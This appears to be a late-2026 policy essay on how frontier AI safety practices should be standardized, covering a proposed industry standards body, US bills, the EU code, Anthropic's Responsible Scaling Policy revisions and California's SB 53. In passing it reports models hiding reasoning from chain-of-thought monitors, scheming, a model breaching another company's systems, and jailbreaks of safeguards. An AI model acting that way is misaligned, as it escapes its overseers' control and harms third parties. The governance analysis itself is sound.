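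OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a shared standards body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Most of these details come from anonymous sources and could change.

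The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is effective largely because the government backs it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules. Without similar legal backing, a developer could leave the AI authority as soon as membership became expensive.

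The White House announced its accord and an executive order on September 29. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The accord set out four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

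The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant partly to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to the year's incidents. But each of the six companies will write its own minimum standards, so the standards may all differ. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord makes the companies more alike in how they are organized, but perhaps not in how they test or protect models.

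### Three bills in Congress

The three bills would go much further, though none has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, such as a future addition to California's transparency act.

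The SAFE AI Act, whose draft text came out on December 2, is the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

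Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt", and it leaves the detailed standards to officials. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a developer would release about six more models before the main rules applied. That delay is a problem for people who argue that there is no time to learn by trial. But officials could use the 18 months to find out which tests work, if someone organized a comparison.

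Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require a license before any release of an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations to assess models. Of the three, it would give a mistaken test the most serious consequences, because an error could keep a model that should have passed off the market or give government approval to one that should have failed.

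The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards, so it wouldn't meet ARI's central demand. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version would have licensed verifiers judge whether each very large developer's framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor certify that the company followed it. An ordinary audit would reward a company for keeping modest promises, but under this bill a weak framework could fail even if the company followed it fully. Two developers could still pass with different tests, and verifiers could change their minds as the science improved.

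The July version set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It also gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But verifiers' judgments could differ, and a developer might look for a lenient verifier. If that happened, developers would hold the same license while meeting standards that vary as widely as today's.

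### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, offers a recognized way to meet them. The code's safety chapter asks developers to write a framework, define their own risk tiers and report serious incidents. They must assess their most capable models for four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code leaves them considerable freedom in choosing tests.

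Developers must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign its code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue if they violate the Act. The code can therefore be more flexible than a statute without depending entirely on developers' goodwill.

The code's list probably explains why Anthropic's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation when its own safety policy doesn't. This is modest evidence that a common rule can fill a gap in a relatively careful company's policy. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models became less manipulative, and nobody has compared developers' practices before and after the code well enough to separate its effect from other changes.

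### Rules written by the leaders

The companies with the most influence over common standards also have the most to gain from keeping rivals out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies deciding what they are.

Gomez fears a familiar effect, in which a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a required set of tests costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 10% of the revenue of one earning $200 million. The larger company could support the rule sincerely and still benefit from it. Gomez's own interest in the matter doesn't make his argument wrong, but Cohere would bear such costs, and it came last in Stelling and colleagues' scoring of safety frameworks.

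Legislators can answer Gomez's objection by tying duties to a company's size. The July FRONTIER Act required transparency reports from all frontier developers, but independent verification only from the very large ones. A standards body could likewise charge its members according to revenue. Tying duties to size works less well if a small company trains a very dangerous model, because a biological weapon does the same damage whichever company's model helped make it. Rules based on a model's abilities would cover that company, but they would also impose the burden Gomez objects to.

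Leading companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers before it leaked in October. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI, by contrast, backed in September, and thinks it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. If Hashim is right, incumbents who write the rules may ask too little of themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what Gomez fears. Both dangers are reasons to have someone else write the rules, as ARI's coalition wants, rather than to have none, since without them the same companies would go on setting their own.

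Moving the work to the government doesn't entirely solve the problem, because officials need expertise that the companies have, and private verifiers may go easy on developers they hope to keep as clients. The July FRONTIER Act tried to address this conflict of interest by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

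### Promises without penalties

Self-regulation is weak because companies can ignore it. The planned authority hasn't announced any enforcement powers, and the White House accord is voluntary. Rubio-Licht argues that an evaluator needs leverage, and that a developer whose model fails should have to fix it or keep it off the market.

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that such standards are a start. A public deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, and if a signatory has no auditor on January 1, reporters and legislators can ask why. A private body could also write and test rules that a legislature later made binding, much as safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and later became law. Antitrust law limits how far rivals can enforce an agreement among themselves, so even willing companies may need the government's help.

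This is a fair defense of voluntary rules as preparation for binding ones, though it is weaker if the voluntary rules persuade legislators that they needn't act. The competition argument also applies to voluntary rules. If a precaution costs each company more than it saves that company, companies are most likely to break a promise to take it when money is short or a rival is ahead, which is when the precaution may matter most.

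### When the minimum becomes the target

Once regulators define how much testing is enough, a company may do no more than that. An employee who wants a further test has to explain why the company should pay for something regulators don't require. If they required only SecureBio's virology questions, for example, a developer could run them, report the score and cancel its expert panels.

Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could pass stronger laws. That freedom doesn't give companies a reason to exceed the bill's standards, but the bill's liability rules might. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so a company that met every standard could still have to pay for the damage. Companies would have less incentive to exceed the standards if courts treated compliance as a defense.

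Several careful developers have weakened their safety commitments with no federal rule in place, so supporters of a minimum can question critics' assumption that these developers would keep doing more without one. A minimum would have limited how far they could weaken those commitments. Officials could also raise the minimum over time toward the best practice that any developer had shown to work, as long as some developers were still trying practices that the rule didn't require.

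## The case for letting developers' methods differ

Officials can raise a minimum standard toward the best practice only if someone knows which practice is best. People who would let methods differ think nobody knows this for most of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Attackers given ten tries at slipping a malicious instruction past a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time.

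Some safety measures that look sensible can backfire. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. If a developer also uses what the monitoring finds to train suspicious reasoning away, the model may learn to hide that reasoning and misbehave anyway. An early rule requiring this training would have seemed prudent, but it might have made the monitoring useless.

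Developers who test in different ways are also less likely to all overlook the same danger. This argument is stronger for finding dangers than for blocking misuse. If one company's test reveals a new danger, the others can check their own models for it. But someone who wants help with a weapon can try each company's model in turn and needs only one filter to fail, so a mixture of good and bad filters may protect the public less than one decent filter that every company uses.

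Bengio and colleagues write that differences between safety frameworks make coordination harder but "may also reveal which approaches prove most effective over time". Learning which approaches work best would require someone to measure the results. Their review also describes an analysis of 20 organizations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

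The remaining argument is that rigid rules written early misdirect effort. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example from AI, and medicine has had official rules that later trials overturned.

### A policy written for chatbots

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, when language models were, as Anthropic (2026) recalls, essentially chat interfaces. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic numbered the sets by AI Safety Level (ASL), so ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. It left the higher levels largely blank and meant to fill them in later.

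Anthropic wanted its safety policy to force its own teams to finish safeguards before a launch, and it hoped rivals would adopt similar policies. It also expected each threshold in the policy to be a public turning point, because a model crossing it would give Anthropic evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, also saw such policies as a way for companies to try out safety practices, so that governments could later require the ones that proved workable. Those practices would give governments a minimum to build on if they took AI risk seriously, and might be the best anyone could get if they didn't. A voluntary pause in AI development was never one of his main aims.

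Problems with the details appeared within a year. Anthropic's change log (2026) lists four ways the company fell short of the first version of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. It updated an autonomy test without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the margin the policy required, which had to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and nobody knew how to predict the effects of such an increase with confidence.

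In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

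If a legislature had copied the first version into law in late 2023, every developer would have had to demonstrate a margin that nobody could measure, on a schedule that left too little time for good tests. This is probably the best evidence in the policy's history for waiting to standardize. But it comes from a company assessing its own lapses, and most companies consider their own deadlines too tight.

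Anthropic has now revised the policy eight times, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

| **Version** | **Date** | **Main changes** |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | First if-then commitments |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Longer testing interval; no tests fixed in advance; less detailed lists of safeguards |
| **2.1** | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated research instead of one; a new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
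| **2.2** | May 2025 | Narrower security standard, with no protection required against sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new risk reports and safety roadmap |
| **3.1** | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated-research threshold |
| **3.2** | April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| **3.3** | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
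| **3.4** | July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again |

### What the policy achieved

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low, though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous. The safeguards include classifiers, which are AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

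Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, at least on weapons. Researchers had to build the classifiers, and engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless work the classifiers blocked, and outside platforms that sold the model had to run the classifiers too. Any of these groups could have stalled the project because it had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership made that harder. Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort, and no one can know what Anthropic would have done without the policy, but his account of how it worked is specific and plausible.

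The testbed partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have one. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a framework much more than its contents. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky thought that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause. In his experience, officials are far more willing to require something developers already do. If he is right, letting companies experiment helps produce standards, but mostly ones that companies find manageable.

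### Where it went wrong

The thresholds proved too ambiguous to create the agreement Anthropic had hoped for. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

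Automated research was similarly hard to assess. One of the old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

Karnofsky thinks the security rules spurred Anthropic to improve its security, but focused too much of the work on a few measures for protecting model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorized access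 to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

The higher levels were out of reach. Readers generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and RAND describes its own top security level as "currently not possible". Yet Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it without pausing development, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds.

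### When a rigid promise helps

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that a binding commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if its author foresaw what the right thing would be, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. A badly chosen commitment also takes up the time of staff who care about safety, leads colleagues who find it silly to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and turns people against safety rules in general. He therefore argues that the less confident a company is that it can write the right commitment, the less it should bind itself. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner may do better chasing a personal best than a world record.

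Suppose a commitment has probability *p* of being the right one. If it is right, it prevents harm worth *B*, and if it is wrong, it does damage worth *C*. The commitment is worth making only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 10 and *C* is 5, the commitment needs more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If *C* rises to 40, it needs more than a four-in-five chance.

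Karnofsky's argument is mostly about *p*, but he and his critics may disagree more about *C*. Someone who thinks a needless pause would only lose a company some revenue will set *C* low and accept a clumsy promise. Karnofsky sets it high because he believes that some rivals close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, and that raising an alarm on weak evidence would make the company look deluded.

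Karnofsky's argument counts against fixed lists of safeguards, whether a company or a government writes them, but much less against having outsiders judge developers' safety. If governments wanted to make AI risk low, he would favor something like drug approval, in which each developer argues that its product is safe and a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. In its current policy, Anthropic likewise concludes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers.

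### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic followed this reasoning in Version 3.0. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards, gave up its general promise to pause, and moved its most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the industry. It stopped listing specific controls for future levels of ability, an approach it now calls "overly rigid". Instead it publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it grades itself.

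The reports make specific claims that critics can dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, bases its case that misaligned models pose little danger on eight numbered claims, one of which is that models probably lack strong covert abilities. A reader who rejects one claim can ask how much of the conclusion still holds.

The roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set out to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to report them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal, did the work and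 judged the result itself, and finishing three months early could mean the goal was too easy.

### The critics' reading

Critics say Anthropic dropped its promises when they became expensive. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that this promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few readers seem to have noticed, and some people have since complained that the company let the promise look more binding than it was.

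The timing of several changes supports the critics. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. That commitment would probably have come due in May, when the company activated ASL-3. The same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard. In February 2026, two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level-researcher threshold, it replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to document how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 doesn't require this document at that level, although the risk reports include some of the same information.

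Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. People also examine a rule most closely just before they have to follow it, so even honest corrections would cluster before deadlines. The dates alone can't show whether these changes were honest corrections. No outsider can refuse a change, since Anthropic's board approves policy changes after consulting the trust.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favorably. Pausing as promised would have made Anthropic fall behind, while keeping the promise but using its escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They think openly dropping the promise was better than either option, and they welcome continued experimentation because the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach".

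They still have serious reservations. A pause would have raised a credible alarm, but admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release probably won't have the same effect. Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, without waiting for its rivals. Other companies might treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own rules without becoming more open. Meta softened its own rule for high-risk models six weeks later, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's change caused this.

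### The threshold arrives

By November 2026 Anthropic had reached the kind of threshold that made its old promise awkward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model didn't meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

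Under its policy before February, Anthropic would probably have had to pause or invoke the escape clause after a finding like this. Critics can reasonably say that the company dropped its promise less than nine months before it would have mattered. But Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer had such consequences, and the announcement fits that prediction too. This support is weak, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such findings.

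On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress in January. So a company with a flexible policy did hold a model back. However, the delay is short, and Anthropic decides when it ends. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes growing criticism of Anthropic by AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies, and reports that its shares jumped after the delay was announced. Executives couldn't have been sure the shares would rise, but since they did, the delay is little evidence of whether the company would accept one that hurt it.

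Amodei (2026) no longer thinks flexibility is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still expects good practices to spread as companies compete for staff and customers, but he also proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. His proposal partly answers Williams and Freund, who had argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

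### Learning over time and learning by comparison

Nearly all of this describes one company revising one document. Anthropic learned from working under its own rules that some were ambiguous, others were impossible to meet, and a few had distracted its staff. It could have learned this even if no other AI developer had existed.

One developer's experience may not show which of two methods works better. Anthropic believes that testing every six months gave better results than testing every three, and it may be right. But its models, staff and testing techniques were all changing in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the schedule. Comparing companies would be more like a trial. An outside team could spend the same number of hours attacking each of three developers' filters, count the successful attacks, and ask what the developer with the strongest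 filter had done differently. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its contest between the automated system and the bug bounty, which took place within one company.

The case is therefore good evidence that whoever writes safety rules for AI should be able to change them quickly, but it is only weak evidence that different companies need different rules. Officials who could revise a common rule every few months might learn most of the same lessons. They would have to work quickly, since Anthropic rewrote its automated-research threshold three times between February and July 2026 and still found it hard to define.

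Developers' methods also varied little when companies were free to choose them. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and many of them used its policy as a model. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds. If Anthropic is right that such thresholds are too ambiguous to produce agreement, most of the industry may have copied the same flaw without any law requiring it.

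Anthropic's current policy has one provision for learning from rivals. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release in the meantime. To use this provision, Anthropic has to know how well its competitors' safeguards work, which companies are reluctant to share.

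METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how reluctant developers can be to share what they know. Anthropic let METR study private evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Evidence about research speed is an extreme case because it may show rivals how to build better models. A filter's failure rate reveals much less, and developers could probably exchange such figures with little commercial harm, as long as they kept the successful attacks private.

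## The case for standardizing reports and measurements but not methods

A developer has little reason to publish how often its filters fail if its rivals keep the same figure secret. Supporters of a middle position would have the law require all developers to publish it. Every developer would test its models, disclose the results and report incidents in a form that outsiders can compare. Each would choose its own safeguards until the comparison showed that some worked better than others.

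In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, they can pass a law that makes companies produce evidence. Under such a law, policymakers trust companies to design their own risk management, because the companies hold much of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence behind it and let public bodies check it. Singer and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned.

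Organizations in different parts of the policy world support this idea. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the same approach as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

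Legal scholars had worked out versions of this approach long before. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described rules that require a company to plan for its own risks but let it choose the plan. Some food safety rules work this way, requiring processors to find where contamination could enter their production lines and to set controls there. Coglianese and Lazer thought such rules suited industries where companies differ widely and officials can't easily measure the results they want. AI fits that description, but officials who can't measure results will also struggle to tell good plans from bad ones.

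Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel offered a partial answer in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). They would let local bodies pursue a public goal in their own way, provided each reports its results in comparable terms. These reports would let officials judge a plan against what others achieve and raise the minimum standard as better practices appear.

### How SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026 and is the main working example of this approach. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large and have much heavier duties.

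| | **What the law requires** | **When** | **What the developer decides** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Large developers publish one covering ten topics, and follow it | Review at least once a year | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| **Transparency report** | All developers give basic facts about the model; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | At or before release | Format, tests and level of detail |
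| **Internal use** | Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Method and schedule |
| **Critical safety incidents** | All developers report them to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; an imminent danger to life goes to a suitable authority within 24 hours | Whether the event meets the definition, in the first instance |

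For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

The law punishes false statements more readily than poor safeguards. A large developer breaks it by misleading the public about its risks, failing to file a document or departing from its own framework. The state attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, each fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the originals for five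 years.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't require any particular outside standard. A developer that explained why it used none of them might still comply. This wording lets the law cover better standards without an amendment. It also gives developers a good deal of control, since a practice they disagree on isn't yet an industry consensus.

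The link is firmer for incident reporting, where California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal rule satisfies the state one too, and if it breaches the federal rule, it also breaches state law.

The legislature declared "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" necessary in the act, but the act doesn't standardize the reports. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for disclosure. The act encourages developers to follow industry best practice in transparency reports but doesn't require it, and a developer can meet the duty with its ordinary system card. The September system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would therefore both seem to comply, although readers can't compare their virus-shell results.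 In Dorf and Sabel's terms, California granted developers the freedom without getting comparable reports in exchange.

Legislators could fix this without choosing the tests. They could require developers to report how they counted refusals, how many attempts the model had and what tools it used, similar to the criteria McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests. SB 53 doesn't name an agency to write such a reporting format.

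### The first year

The first serious test of the reporting rules exposed a gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face reportable under SB 53.

The definition helps explain why, since a model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of its conditions. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only if one of these injures or kills someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which probably means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

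This is a bad threshold for a law meant to gather early evidence. Officials would hear about a catastrophe anyway. They most need reports of events that did little damage but could have done more, because those are common enough to learn from.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Newsom asked for advice on extending SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" to a range of loss-of-control incidents. Writing a better definition may be hard. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 itself defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower chapter includes model tampering that damages only property,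 while the one that triggers a report doesn't.

From January 2027, the act requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The yearly review doesn't include the definition of an incident, which was the first part to fail.

Outsiders will also learn too little from the incident reports to compare developers' methods. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries in 2027, but these will be anonymized and aggregated, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Anonymity may encourage companies to report freely, but it means that only state officials could check whether developers with one kind of monitoring have fewer escapes than developers with another.

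Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the 13 authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues also expect California's early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape its approach for years, so reporting rules can also become hard to change.

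New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds broad agreement among governments on how to regulate frontier AI, but continuing disagreement on key definitions and scope. If three states define an incident differently, nobody can combine their incident counts, and a developer has to judge each event against three definitions.

### Proposals for shared metrics

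A common report format shows how each developer reached its number, but two developers' numbers may still measure different things. Some researchers therefore also want agreement on what to measure.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that developers' capability thresholds are too vague and too different for outsiders to compare companies. The paper proposes replacing them with a standardized list of precursory capabilities, the component skills that a model needs before it can do something very dangerous. For a biological weapon, these might include troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure and designing DNA that escapes a supplier's screening. Observers are more likely to agree on whether a model can do one narrow task than on whether it gives "meaningful" help to a novice.

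International or national standards bodies would write the list, perhaps starting from a preliminary consensus at the Frontier Model Forum, and safety frameworks would adopt it by reference. Each developer would remain responsible for its own safeguards. At set points in a model's development, the developer would make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and choose safeguards based on what the argument established and with how much confidence.

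Pistillo's scheme would also standardize which dangers the industry looks for if its common list replaced each company's thresholds. He reports that OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, didn't cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Within about a year, OpenAI's newer models had raised concerns about scheming. A common list written in 2023 would probably have omitted it too, leaving every developer with the same gap.

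Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared five developers' frameworks with the general risk-management standards that older industries use, and found that the frameworks often leave basic reasoning unstated. For example, a framework may require safeguards above a certain score without giving the likelihood or severity of harm at that score. The researchers recommend that future standards require developers to justify each threshold, tie it to severity and likelihood, explain how they combine results from different techniques, and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards.

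Most of these recommendations specify what a developer should explain but let it decide what to do. Anthropic could keep using expert panels and OpenAI could keep using question sets, but each would have to translate its findings into an estimate of how much more likely an attack had become. The estimates would be rough, and a company could skew them in its own favor, but they would be easier to debate than a panel rating of 2 out of 4 and a score of 55.8%, because both would be estimates of the same thing.

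The older standards would also borrow from frontier developers' frameworks. These frameworks often provide for third-party testing, which the older standards rarely include, and some set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly address.

### When the common test is itself premature

The middle position depends on measurement being ready for standards before safeguards are. Measurement may not be ready, because the science of safety testing is still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score.

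Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's safety policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic inferred it under the policy from observable evidence, such as test scores and the results of simulated attacks. Such an instrument needs to be reliable, meaning that different assessors get the same reading, and valid, meaning that the reading reflects what they want to know. An instrument can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low.

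Requiring every developer to use the same test makes results more reliable but not more valid, and it may hide a lack of validity because agreement among developers looks like confirmation. Kasirzadeh also notes that several models might be dangerous together even if each falls below the threshold alone. Even perfectly uniform reports could miss this danger if every company reports on its own models one at a time.

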